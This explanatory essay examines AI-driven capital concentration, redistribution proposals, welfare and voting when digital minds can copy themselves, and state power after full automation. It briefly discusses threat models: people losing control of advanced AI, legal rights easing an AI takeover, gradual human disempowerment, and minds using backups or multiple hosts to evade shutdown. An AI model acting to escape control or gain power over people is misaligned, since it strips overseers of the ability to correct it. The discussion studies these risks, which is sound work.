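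Competition erodes fortunes that depend on a lack of rivals. New chip makers, for example, could eventually take away most of the profit that Nvidia and its suppliers earn. But competition doesn't eliminate the ordinary interest that every owner of a robot factory earns. Competition may also create fewer new fortunes than it does now. Today, people who start with little money can get rich by founding companies, but Trammell and Patel expect the entrepreneurs of an automated economy to be programs that somebody already owns.

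A tax could stop the divergence. If the saver paid 44 per cent of all returns in tax and reinvested 90 per cent of the rest, the two fortunes would grow at the same rate. The same tax would work at any rate of return, but if a government waited ten years to impose it, the gap would be far larger with returns of 30 per cent than with returns of 5 per cent.

### The critics and the authors' answers

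The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share, but he doubts that it would go all the way to 100 per cent. If people are still worth paying for something, capital income can only swamp wages if owners never stop accumulating. That requires

$$R > d + \rho$$

where *R* is what one more machine earns in a year as a fraction of its price, *d* is the fraction of its value it loses, and *ρ* is the return savers want for waiting, perhaps 3 to 5 per cent. Rapid progress makes machines obsolete sooner. If they lose 30 per cent of their value a year and savers want 3 per cent, each new machine must earn more than 33 per cent, however many there already are. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with a capital share of 70 or 80 per cent.

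Obsolescence is the weaker part of this argument. A chip that loses 30 per cent of its value because new chips have become 30 per cent cheaper still does the same work, and its owner can now double the number of chips for less money. Chips would also be a tiny part of Binder's automated economy, whose growth rate of 59 per cent a year already allows for replacing worn-out equipment. Albrecht's point that returns must stay high for ever for the spiral to continue is stronger, because good land and energy sites will eventually run short. But the spiral could still concentrate wealth enormously before then, and the winners might own those sites as well.

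Albrecht's other objection is that taxing capital hurts workers. Suppose output depends on labour and capital with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, and savers require a 5 per cent return after tax. If the government takes half of all returns, investments must earn 10 per cent before tax, so people stop building machines until they are scarce enough to earn that much. Ignoring depreciation, output falls from 100 to 74 and wages fall from 70 to 52. The tax raises 11, so workers are worse off even if the government gives them all of it.

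This is a good reason not to introduce such a tax while wages are still most people's main income. It is a much weaker reason at the end of the process, when workers have few wages left to lose. Trammell and Patel write that the tax would then do more damage than it does today, because less saving means slower growth in an economy that grows by accumulating capital. They would tax capital anyway, since they see hardly any other way to limit inequality.

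In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows obviously from their premises, but he attacks the premises they left unstated. These are that people survive, keep control of their investments against far cleverer minds and go on owning most of the capital, and that governments respect property claims as large as a galaxy. Mowshowitz also quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who finds it odd that AI could become so capable and still be "governed by property laws as commonly understood in 2025". Thompson thinks it more realistic that people would lose control of such AI. If they didn't, he would expect ideas about property to change a great deal in an age of abundance.

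Trammell and Patel reply to this only in part. They say their essay works out what follows from Piketty's model, and they do not try to predict everything else AI might do. Thompson's second point also supports their case more than it weakens it, because a public that no longer respected vast fortunes would be quite likely to vote for the taxes they propose.

Mowshowitz and Patel disagree more deeply about whether inequality matters. Mowshowitz would be delighted to have a thousand times his present wealth while somebody else owned galaxies, and he thinks a very small tax could keep everyone in luxury. By his account, Patel replies that such a gap would be hard to justify even if everyone had $10 million a year. Mowshowitz is more persuaded by the argument that great wealth turns into political power. Trammell and Patel also make this argument, and it is why they want to redistribute capital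 as well as the income from it.

### Who owns AI hardware in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft are among the largest owners of AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing capacity from companies like these. CoreWeave and similar rental firms buy their chips with borrowed money, so their lenders also have a claim on the income. Some data centres belong to developers who lease the building to whoever owns the chips inside. No public register records the owner of every chip, so any breakdown of ownership is an estimate.

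Since most of the big owners are public companies, their profits belong to their shareholders. Trammell and Patel give the distribution of publicly traded shares among American households in 2023:

| Households, by wealth | Share of stocks | Their part of an extra $100 billion in dividends |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% | $54 billion |
| Next 9% | 39% | $39 billion |
| Next 40% | 6% | $6 billion |
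| Poorest 50% | 1% | $1 billion |

That works out at roughly $41,000 for each household in the top 1 per cent and $15 for each household in the poorest half. Shares in AI companies may be distributed a little differently from shares in general, but hardly enough to change these figures much. Foreign investors and governments own some of the hardware too, and American firms have been building data centres in the Gulf states because energy is plentiful there.

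### How much would have to change hands

The amount of redistribution depends on its purpose. Tabarrok, in *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), asks how much it would take to give workers as a group the income they would have had without AI. In that comparison, the economy grows by 2 per cent a year and labour receives 60 per cent of output. The necessary transfer, as a share of output, is

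$$T = 60\% \times \frac{Y_0}{Y_1} - \text{labour share}$$

where *Y*₀ is output without AI and *Y*₁ is output with it. Tabarrok works out three cases over ten years.

| View of AI | Growth per year | Labour share after ten years | Transfer, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few jobs automated, little growth | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| New tasks for people as well as automation | 4.1% | 51.4% | 0 |
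| Three-quarters of labour income displaced | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

Even the last case looks affordable. Tabarrok notes elsewhere that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020, during a recession. He also suggests shifting taxes from labour to consumption, so that owners pay a larger share. When labour's share of income is 45 per cent, every dollar shifted saves workers 55 cents.

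That method can cover less of the transfer as wages disappear. Federal payroll taxes now raise about 6 per cent of GDP, but at the same rates they would raise about 2.3 per cent if labour's share fell to 22.9 per cent. Abolishing them would then cover less than half of the 5.3 per cent transfer.

Looking only at the ten-year horizon also misses the hardest period. If wages vanished at once and output then grew by 30 per cent a year, replacing the lost wages would take 47 per cent of output after one year, 18 per cent after five and 5.3 per cent after ten. The share falls because output grows faster than the cost of replacing wages, so the government would be least able to afford support in the early years, when people would need it most.

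Tabarrok's target also lets the gap between owners and everyone else grow. In the ten-year example, former workers would be as well off as in a world without AI but would receive about a twentieth of total income. People worried about the political power of the rich would not accept that, even if those worried about poverty might.

### Raising the money when capital is the only input

In an economy with no need for labour, the growth rate is the return on capital multiplied by the fraction of that return that owners reinvest. A tax slows growth if it moves money from people who would reinvest it to people who would spend it.

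| Tax | Who pays | Effect on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Returns or wealth | Owners of capital | Slows it, unless recipients save as much as owners do |
| Consumption | Whoever spends | Little or none |
| Land and minerals | Owners of sites | None, but it can't raise more than the rent |
| Use of AI models | AI companies and their customers | Slows it, because minds help to build more hardware |

Suppose capital returns 30 per cent a year and owners reinvest 90 per cent of that, so the economy grows at 27 per cent a year, compounded continuously. The government then taxes all returns at 20 per cent and distributes the money. If the recipients spend all of it, growth falls to 21.6 per cent. After 20 years the economy is 75 times its starting size, but a third as large as it would have been without the tax. If the recipients instead reinvest 90 per cent of the money, growth stays at 27 per cent.

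Owners could also move their investments abroad to avoid a capital tax. If one of two equal countries raises its tax and investors put all their returns into the other, Trammell and Patel estimate that the low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade at a 5 per cent return, and in less than a year at 100 per cent. Today a tax haven can't become a large economy because it has too few workers, but a haven full of robots could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. A capital tax would therefore need far more international agreement than it does now, and countries would gain far more by breaking that agreement.

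The economist Tom Holden pressed Trammell and Patel to consider taxing consumption instead. In a note added in January 2026, they agree that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, wouldn't discourage saving. But owners who reinvest 90 per cent of their income spend little, so raising 5.3 per cent of output from them would take a tax of about 113 per cent on everything they bought. The saver would still end up with nearly all the capital, because the tax doesn't apply to reinvested returns.

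Korinek and Lockwood (2026) expect consumption taxes to work well at first but become inadequate once self-directed AI systems use a growing share of resources for their own ends. They compare taxing AI at that stage to harvesting a resource that grows back, such as fish. If the stock returns 30 per cent a year, a public that takes 15 per cent of it each year at first gets five times as much as one that takes 3 per cent, but after 13 years the 3 per cent harvest is larger. The best rate therefore depends on how much people care about the future, and those who have just lost their wages may not be able to wait 13 years for the larger harvest.

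Taxes on land don't drive anything abroad or discourage anyone from building. Natural resources now earn at most about 5 per cent of world income, according to Trammell and Patel, so taxing them might pay for Tabarrok's transfer but couldn't equalise wealth. If sites for power and computing became scarce, rents would be a larger share of income and the same tax would raise much more.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, propose that sellers collect a surcharge on each use of an AI model. *Rethinking taxation for the age of AI* objects that this assumes the profits will go to whoever sells the computing. If AI became a cheap commodity, they might go to companies with valuable data instead. Closed production adds another problem, because taxed minds would design the chip plant, operate it and run on the chips it makes, so the tax would accumulate at each stage. *Economic Governance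 of Autonomous Agents and Robots* summarises research that favours a temporary tax on robots while displaced workers can't easily change jobs, but that argument no longer applies once there are no jobs to change to.

### Giving people income or giving them capital

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of distributing money, leaving aside how governments raise it. They rank the proposals by how much control people get over the capital itself. From least to most control, the proposals are charity by the rich, a basic income, a public fund and universal shares.

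A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, and its effect on growth depends on the tax that funds it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* considers linking the payment to total output or total capital so that it keeps up with a fast-growing economy. This scheme would give citizens no assets, so they would depend on future governments to keep paying. Trammell and Ho think pessimists overstate the risk that payments would stop, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value.

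Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay for the DeepMind Institute, judge eleven policies by their effects on welfare and people's democratic power, their feasibility, and how well they would work in different futures. A DeepMind research paper with the same title assesses 24 policies and recommends starting with a negative income tax, which tops up low incomes. With a threshold of $20,000 and a rate of 50 per cent, a person with no income would receive $10,000 and one earning $8,000 would receive $6,000. Its great advantage is that nobody has to predict how far wages will fall, because it costs little while most people have jobs and expands automatically if they lose them. The recommendation came from an automated evaluation by multiple agents, which can compare policies against stated criteria but can't show how real taxpayers would behave.

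Under a public fund, the state owns shares and either pays the dividends to citizens, as Alaska does, or spends them on services, as Norway does. Taxpayers pay for the shares unless companies hand them over in exchange for permits or land. A fund still collects dividends when a company moves abroad, so it is less vulnerable to capital flight than a tax.

But a public fund has to reinvest as much of its returns as private owners do to keep its share of capital. Suppose it owns 20 per cent of all capital at a 30 per cent return, and private owners reinvest 90 per cent of their returns. If the fund does the same, growth is unaffected and it keeps its 20 per cent. If it pays out half its returns, it owns about 2 per cent after 20 years. Its payments would have grown twentyfold by then, so voters might not notice how little of the economy they still owned.

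Universal shares, often called universal basic capital, would give each citizen her own assets, along with a shareholder's vote. If most people sold their shares and spent the money, growth would slow and ownership would become concentrated again, so many versions restrict sales. Trammell and Ho see three reasons for the state to hand out capital instead of cash that people could use to buy shares: people may save too little, widespread ownership protects everyone from a few very powerful owners, and a large fund can make investments that individuals can't. They also imagine an extreme version in which each owner can switch off her machines, much as a worker can go on strike, though they warn of immense risks if this were done badly with critical infrastructure.

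AI companies have shown some interest in sharing ownership. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that unprecedented unemployment might call for a basic income, public funds or equity sharing, but expresses less certainty about the right answers there. Another idea is a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits if they capture too large a share of the economy. The companies' shareholders would pay, and growth would suffer only if the recipients saved less than the shareholders would have. Noema's *Here’s How To Share AI’s Future Wealth* questions plans that rely entirely on redistributing money afterwards, whether through a windfall clause or a basic income.

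OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested giving everyone a share of a powerful model's computing capacity, to use, sell or donate. One kilowatt of equipment for each of 340 million Americans would cost about $13 trillion and use more than half as much electricity as the country does now. At competitive prices, each person could rent out that kilowatt and keep $2,660 a year after setting aside money to replace the equipment. Someone who set nothing aside would have $7,600 a year, but only until the chips wore out. A permanent right to a fixed fraction of the country's computing capacity would avoid that problem, but somebody else would have to buy the replacement chips.

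## Welfare payments and votes when citizens can be copied

Giving every citizen an equal share of computing capacity or an equal basic income requires a list of citizens, and so does holding an election. Today nobody can add to that list at will, because pregnancy takes nine months, a child needs another eighteen years to become a voter, and an immigrant needs a government's permission. A digital citizen with spare hardware could add a thousand adult copies of itself to the list in an afternoon.

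In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that copying digital minds brings widely accepted principles into conflict. Most democracies hold that welfare should be paid without discrimination, that every adult should have an equal vote, and that people should be free to decide how many children to have. A state can keep to all three principles while its citizens reproduce slowly, but not if some citizens are cheap to copy and have the same moral standing as everyone else.

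### A basic income shared with copies

Suppose a public fund pays ten million people $20,000 a year each, or $200 billion in all. One million digital minds then gain an equal claim, and their number doubles every year.

| Years after minds gain the claim | Digital minds | Payment to each recipient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | $18,182 |
| 3 | 8 million | $11,111 |
| 5 | 32 million | $4,762 |
| 7 | 128 million | $1,449 |
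| 10 | 1,024 million | $193 |

After ten years, the payment would support a person at the American poverty guideline for four and a half days. It would cover a full year of running an artificial agent that costs $170 a year, with $23 left over. Shulman and Bostrom expect an equal payment to fall like this towards the subsistence level of a digital mind.

The payment would also finance the copying. At the start, each extra copy costs $170 a year and brings in about $18,000. Anyone who can keep the difference, whether the original mind or a company that owns the copies, profits from making more. Copying stays profitable until about 1.2 billion recipients share the fund and each gets $170.

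Economic growth would delay the fall. If the fund grew ninetyfold every ten years, as output does in Hanson's growth model, it could still pay each mind about $17,400 after ten years, but only about $1,500 after twenty. The payment would fall because the number of minds grows faster than the fund, about a thousandfold every ten years.

*Questions about and Objections to*, a response to the paper, argues that Shulman and Bostrom do not clearly distinguish between one digital mind having a stronger claim than any human and a great many minds having ordinary claims that add up. The distinction is fair, but the basic income runs out even if no digital mind has a stronger claim than a person.

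The state could instead value a year of life equally, whoever lives it, and spend the money where it buys the most life, which means on whoever is cheapest to keep alive. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, the money that could keep a human alive for a day would run a digital mind for a year. At the poverty guideline, supporting an American costs about $43 a day, enough to run the $170-a-year agent for three months. By the tenth year, running all 1,024 million agents would cost $174 billion and leave $2,600 for each person, and ten weeks later nothing would be left for people.

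This rule doesn't favour every digital mind. At 2026 prices, an emulation that needs 10¹⁶ operations a second would run for less than five hours on $43, so people would get the money first.

### Making voters before an election

Digital minds would outnumber people in the fourth year of the example, when the payment would still be about $10,000. The new majority could then change the rules on welfare and property.

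A maker could also create the voters just before an election. Running ten million agents that each cost $170 a year costs less than $5 million for one day, if about 200 megawatts of computing equipment is available. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *New in Draft*, imagines a wealthy "Robo-Elon" who makes a million duplicates in time to register for the November elections, or the day before a census. Schwitzgebel's earlier *How Robots and Monsters Might Break* (2015) describes a similar creature that divides into a million individuals, claims rights for each of them, and can later merge back into one.

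Making new copies wait before they can vote would prevent anyone from gaining votes by copying digital minds just before an election. But a seven-year wait, which immigrants often face before they can apply for citizenship, would only delay a digital majority from the fourth year to the eleventh.

The law professor Ryan Calo describes a "Copy or Vote Paradox" in *What Ex Machina's Alex Garland Gets Wrong About Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines an AI that has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the US Supreme Court described procreation as a basic civil right. The AI claims the right to copy itself, and its copies then ask for representation in Congress and a path to the vote. Calo argues that a state could not grant both rights without overwhelming its system of government. Shulman and Bostrom describe a similar dilemma for welfare, in which a state has to treat digital minds worse than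 people who have no greater moral standing, restrict the digital minds' reproduction, or do some of each.

The simplest answer would be to give votes and payments only to humans, and many voters might prefer it. In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts' median guesses were that ten years after the first digital mind is created, half of citizens would support basic protection from harm for digital minds, but only 30 per cent would support wider civil rights.

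Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, illustrate the moral harm of exclusion with Emma, an AI with a mind like an ordinary adult's, who has to live under laws and economic rules but cannot vote, own property or make binding contracts. *personhood for digital minds is good* adds that exclusion might also harm human voters, because digital voters would be better informed and might choose better policies. But better information mainly helps voters pursue their own interests, and digital voters' interests may differ from those of people living on a basic income.

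Copying causes far fewer problems for some rights than it does for voting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a case for letting digital people hold property, make contracts and sue humans who harm them. Protecting a million copies from theft doesn't make anyone else's property less secure. But the paper warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

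Doubts about whether digital minds are persons don't remove the problem either. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel considers AI systems that are 15 per cent likely to be conscious and deserving of rights. If each of the 1,024 million minds in the example had 15 per cent of a vote, they would still have 154 million votes, and people would have ten million.

### Bonds, permits and taxes

Shulman and Bostrom defend limits on copying digital minds by comparing it to very fast human reproduction. If people could pour garden waste into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes, a few people could have enough children to bankrupt any welfare system, and human societies would surely regulate the reactors. Similar limits on digital minds would then be a response to how fast they reproduce rather than to their being digital.

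One such limit is a bond that covers the new mind's needs. At a 5 per cent return, $3,400 would pay an agent's $170 annual running cost indefinitely, while a mind that costs $8,500 a year would need $170,000. This would protect the public fund only if bonded copies gave up their claim to the $20,000 annual payment, since a bond large enough to replace that payment would be $400,000. A bond also would not stop a rich maker who wanted obedient voters. Bonds for ten million agents would cost $34 billion, and the agents' votes could control a fund that pays out $200 billion a year.

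Permits directly limit the number of digital minds. If they let the digital population grow by 1 per cent a year, there would be 1.1 million minds after ten years, and each recipient would still get about $18,000. Schwitzgebel points out that a looser limit of one copy per mind per year would still allow a thousandfold increase in a decade. The state would also need rules against deletion, because an owner with a fixed number of permits could erase an old mind to make room for a better one.

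Hanson argued that without a world government or strong agreements between many states, a ban would only delay emulations until some country allowed them. A country with strict permits could protect its elections and welfare fund by refusing citizenship to minds copied abroad, just as countries now turn away most would-be immigrants. But a neighbour whose workforce doubled every year might soon have a far larger economy and army.

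Giving full rights to unlicensed copies made at home would reward breaking the law, but giving them none would make them an underclass because of something their maker did. In *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion about democracy among emulations started by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, one participant suggested that an illegal copy should take over its maker's property and rights. Another asked what would happen to a hundred copies, each with a hundredth of a vote and a hundredth of a guaranteed income.

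In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies. This would remove much of the incentive to make them, but it would punish the copies for their maker's crime. Bostrom and Shulman also accept that the state would have to monitor private computers. They propose having a digital mind search the hardware, report whether it found a crime, and then erase its memory of everything else.

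Hanson preferred taxing copies to banning them. In his contract-law example, 500,000 copies each earn $12,000, the least they will accept. A tax of $3,000 a copy would raise the going rate to $15,000 and cut the number of copies to 400,000. It would bring in $1.2 billion, enough to pay $12,000 a year to each of the 100,000 lawyers who originally did the work. Hanson noted that if each copy is counted separately, the tax and payment take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. He also warned that especially heavy taxes on emulations might be unwise, because a segregated group is more likely to revolt.

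### Dividing one vote and one income

Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that anyone who makes duplicates might have to share their own vote with them. A participant in *Ideas wanted* proposed the same rule for human children as well as copies, so that the total voting power never changes. The rule works well against a mind that splits into a million copies before an election and merges afterwards, because the copies would have one vote between them. If the state divided incomes the same way, a $20,000 payment could support 117 agents that cost $170 each, or two minds that cost $8,500 each.

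Dividing a citizen's vote and welfare payment among copies becomes harder to defend as the copies live apart. Schwitzgebel describes an AI scientist whose duplicate stays at home to raise their child. After twenty years the two might have little in common, yet each would have half a vote and $10,000, while every human neighbour had a whole vote and $20,000. Human parents, by contrast, keep their whole vote when a child turns eighteen and gains one. A mind produced by ten successive splits would have about a thousandth of a vote, even if it had never copied itself.

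The state could let a copy's share grow into a full vote over eighteen years, but this would only delay the growth in the number of full votes. It could also give full votes to copies that had become different enough from their originals. One participant in the discussion thought such a test would be too easy to cheat, and another feared it would amount to the government deciding how citizens should vote.

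Dividing votes also assumes that the maker has a vote to divide. A company has none, so ten million agents it had newly trained would have none either. If the law gave each agent a full vote, companies would have a strong reason to train agents that vote the way the companies want.

### Counting families or machines

A state that gave one vote and one income to each family of copies would not have to keep track of every new copy. But it would give a mind with no copies as much as a family of a million, whose members would each get two cents a year from an income of $20,000.

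It would also have to decide where one family ends and another begins. Schwitzgebel imagines AI parents who blend their parameters (the numbers that determine how their minds work) to make a child, and every case between such a blend and an exact duplicate. If a small edit is enough to start a new family, makers will use small edits to create more families. If it isn't, all the agents that a company derives from one model might count as a single citizen.

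Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, face the same difficulty when they ask which AI should answer for an accident. Agents can split, merge and disappear, and even one agent may consist of several copies running on different models. The paper proposes attaching legal identity to a pool of money and computing resources that AI agents manage and humans own. This makes sense for liability, because dividing the pool in two doesn't create more money, but giving each pool a vote would bring back the incentive to split.

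Counting machines is no easier because, as Shiller notes, one piece of hardware may run several models. Shiller considers measuring the total amount of cognitive work instead. If votes were allotted by cognitive work, those who could afford more computing would get more votes. If every mind had one vote regardless of speed, makers could multiply votes by running many slow copies for the price of one fast one.

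Copy families might instead elect representatives. Hanson thought that large families would find obvious candidates for the legislature, presumably because members would trust someone with their own memories and values. If larger families got more seats, a family could gain seats by copying its members. If digital minds as a whole had a fixed number of seats, a billion of them would have no more say than a million did, and a majority that large might not accept this for long.

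One participant in *Ideas wanted* suggested building a representative from memories that citizens contribute, with duplicates removed. Copying a mind would then add little influence, since copies have similar memories. But a rich maker could still gain influence by producing minds with varied, cheaply simulated experiences.

### Equal standing and special duties

Shulman and Bostrom test these arrangements against two principles from earlier work by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Both apply to beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience. Under *substrate non-discrimination*, such beings have the same moral status even if one runs on neurons and the other on chips. Under *ontogeny non-discrimination*, they also have the same moral status if they differ only in how they came into existence. An emulation that thinks and feels exactly as a human does would therefore have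 a human's moral status, even if someone made it yesterday.

Equal status does not always require equal treatment. Bostrom and Shulman point out that doctors may give a life-saving treatment to a younger patient, who will benefit from it for longer, without assigning the older patient a lower status. A limit on copying could be consistent with equal status if it applied to anyone able to copy themselves, human or digital. A welfare fund reserved for biological people would violate equal status unless there was some further justification.

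The principles are difficult to apply because nobody can check whether two beings have the same conscious experience. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) try to avoid this question in *Artificial Persons*. Following the philosopher John Rawls, they treat a being as a person for political purposes if it has a sense of justice and can form and pursue its own idea of a good life. They argue that an AI without feelings could meet this standard, though no current system does.

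They do not think such an AI should simply receive the rights humans have now. One person, one vote relies on people being easy to count, and they see no clear way to count the persons in a system that can split and merge. They ask whether humans and artificial persons should share a constitution or live as two separate peoples under something like international law. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* similarly criticizes Bostrom and Shulman's proposals as too conservative and too close to declarations of human rights.

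If humans and digital minds were separate peoples, digital minds could no longer dilute the human fund or outvote humans in human elections. The two sides would still have to divide land, energy and hardware, and a side that grew a hundredfold might want a new division. A human citizen who became an emulation might also lose her vote and pension.

Humans might instead argue that they deserve priority because people have special duties to their own community. States already spend far more on their citizens than on poorer foreigners, and many moral theories allow parents to put their own children first. Shulman and Bostrom take this argument seriously but warn that people have used similar ones to justify racial oppression. It may also fail to favour humans, since a digital assistant who has worked with a family for ten years is more a part of that family's community than a stranger on the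 other side of the world.

### Keeping 0.01 per cent for humanity

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise that doesn't depend on settling who deserves more. They compare three ways of dividing all resources between humans and digital minds that turn resources into well-being far more efficiently than people can:

| Policy | To humans | To digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
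| C | 0.01% | 99.99% |

Someone who wants the greatest total well-being should find C about 99.99 per cent as good as B. Most people might find it more than 90 per cent as good as A, because digital minds would make the economy so large that even a tiny share of it would make them very rich. Anyone unsure which side will win, or which moral theory is right, therefore has a reason to agree to C in advance.

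The economy would have to be 10,000 times larger before 0.01 per cent of it equalled everything humanity produces now. If it doubled every two years, that would take about 27 years. If electricity use grew in proportion, it would reach 35,000 terawatts, and the waste heat alone would warm the Earth severely. So the compromise would leave people poorer than they are now unless industry moved into space or used much less energy for each unit of output.

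A strict utilitarian could still object that, in an economy able to support a trillion minds, humanity's 0.01 per cent could support another 100 million of them. Humans could object that their share is too small. Bostrom and Shulman later listed other possible minimums, including a quadrillionth of all accessible resources for each person, which comes to only 0.0008 per cent for eight billion people. Their most generous minimum is about 10 per cent for humanity, broadly distributed. Broad distribution matters as much as the total, because a few owners could otherwise hold the whole human share.

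Even if everyone agrees on a share for humans, digital minds could take it once they are a huge majority. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. They compare this to the protection societies already give to minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

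### Designing minds to agree

Many people would object to genetically engineering children to be loyal to their parents' generation, even if the children grew up happy. Designing digital minds to accept humanity's privileges seems wrong in the same way.

Shulman and Bostrom offer two replies. First, parents can leave a child with the preferences it would naturally have, but programmers have to give a new AI some preferences, so they may as well choose ones with good results. Second, an engineered child's other desires might conflict with the added one, whereas a digital mind could be free of such inner conflict, especially if its respect for humans hardly affected the rest of its life.

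The reply that makers have to start with some preferences works better for artificial agents than for emulations, which begin with the values of the person they came from. Changing those values is much closer to altering an existing adult. Even for an artificial agent, having to choose doesn't make every choice acceptable. Emma's makers, for example, stopped her from developing any political views because they didn't want to annoy customers.

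The absence of inner conflict is not enough either. Bostrom and Shulman say that consent is unreliable protection when someone has engineered it, or when employers copy one unusually compliant mind that agrees to hard conditions into an enormous underclass. They would try not to create minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist. That standard could permit designing contented minds to respect a small human share, but not designing minds to tolerate misery.

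The same method could decide elections. A company that knows how to make minds reliably loyal to humanity could make them loyal to itself. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once anyone can mass-produce supporters for any cause, a society must change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate who makes minds. Regulators would then have to inspect the values of new citizens before letting them vote, and a government with that power could choose its own electorate.

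## State power and legal rights when production needs no people

A government that picked its own electorate would still depend on everyone else if they did the work, paid the taxes and served in the army. Closed production would end that dependence. Several writers argue that it would also remove the main reason governments have for treating people well. Their argument has four premises:

1. Rulers provide schools, honest courts and elections partly because these raise revenue or help them stay in power.
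2. When machines produce everything, governments can live off the machines and gain nothing by making people more productive.
3. Robots and digital minds can replace soldiers, police and officials, so people can no longer put pressure on a ruler by refusing to serve.
4. Laws and customs that protect people won't last if the powerful have no other reason to keep them.

Binder compares citizens to horses, which pulled ploughs and carried cavalry until engines made them unnecessary. Citizens who neither pay taxes nor fight could also become unnecessary to the state and lose their influence over it. Rulers with oil wells can already ignore their people, so he thinks full automation could put every government in that position.

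Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, treat public services as investments. Suppose the state spends $150,000 educating a child, who then pays $300,000 more in tax over a lifetime. The state gains $150,000. If nobody will pay for the graduate's work, the state loses the $150,000 it spent. They use this reasoning to answer people who say that parents will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but the government would have no financial reason to fund the schools.

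Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence without anyone planning it. Companies, ministries and armies would each replace people because their rivals were doing so. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can bend a cruel rule, but their automated replacements might do neither. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that the usual remedy, in which the state pays everyone an income from AI profits, would make people depend on the state for their living just as the state stops depending on them.

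The fourth premise is the weakest. Governments already spend heavily on retired people, who no longer bring in revenue by working. But retired people vote, and their votes count because soldiers and officials accept election results. The argument therefore depends more on armies and police being automated than on governments losing tax revenue.

Supporting people would also take a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy, so a ruler with a little goodwill could easily afford it. But refusing would have no consequences for a ruler who lacked that goodwill.

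### The comparison with oil states

Oil states are the closest thing to a test of this argument because their governments get much of their money from oil rather than their citizens' work. *The Intelligence Curse* takes two examples from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that oil rulers normally keep the money for a small circle, but that some build welfare states when they fear a revolt.

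Norway did far better than either. When it found oil, it had been a stable democracy for decades, with capable and mostly honest officials. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but fairly strong democracies did not.

Norway's experience is evidence that a democracy can handle a windfall, which is encouraging for today's rich democracies. But Norway, like every democracy so far, still needs its people. Oil provides only about 30 per cent of the state's revenue, and Norwegians do the country's work and staff its army.

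Some researchers doubt that there is a resource curse. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over many decades instead of comparing oil states with other states. They found that countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals. On this view, many oil states were already autocracies before anyone drilled. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to harm democracy only around the 1970s, when governments took over the industry from foreign companies and began to keep the profits. If they are right, oil's effect on democracy depends on whether the money goes directly to the ruler.

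AI could be worse than oil in this respect. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and they still need engineers, soldiers and foreign customers. Drago and Laine expect surveillance and cheap drones to remove the threat of revolt that seems to have helped the Omanis. But AI companies compete, whereas an oil field has one owner. If rivals keep releasing cheaper models, there may be little profit to fund the government, though it could still tax hardware and land.

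### Whoever holds the hardware

Digital minds would depend on others even more than people do. Whoever runs the computer can pause a mind, slow it down, copy it or delete it. A backup held elsewhere protects the mind from deletion, but the backup can't think or work until someone runs it. Encryption might hide a mind's thoughts from its host, but it would slow the mind down, and the host could still cut the power.

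Control over power and repairs therefore works like control over food, on very different timescales:

| What an opponent controls | Effect on the minds inside a data centre |
|---|---|
| The building | They stop at once |
| The power line | They stop when the backup fuel runs out, usually after a day or two |
| Spare parts | If 9 per cent of chips fail each year, 62 per cent still work after five years |
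| Supply of new chips | Most capacity is gone after five to eight years |

If a digital mind owns its chips, no landlord can take them away, but the power company can still cut off its electricity. A country that makes no chips could defy its suppliers for several years, which might be long enough to build its own chip industry.

The number of hosts also affects how much of its earnings a mind can keep. The contract reviewer earns $12,000 a year and costs $8,500 to run. If hosts compete, they charge about $8,500 and the mind keeps about $3,500. A host could charge the full $12,000 if it were the only one, or if it refused to release the mind's file. A legal right to take one's file elsewhere would therefore matter as much as having other hosts.

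| Who holds the hardware | Digital minds | People |
|---|---|---|
| One state | Can't leave except by going abroad | Have one place to enforce limits on copying, but the state can also shut down its opponents' digital staff |
| A few firms | Can move, unless the firms agree to shut them out | Can regulate the firms through the state, unless the state relies on them for its own digital staff |
| Many competing hosts | Can leave a bad host | Have more protection from any one host, but illegal copies can also find somewhere to run |
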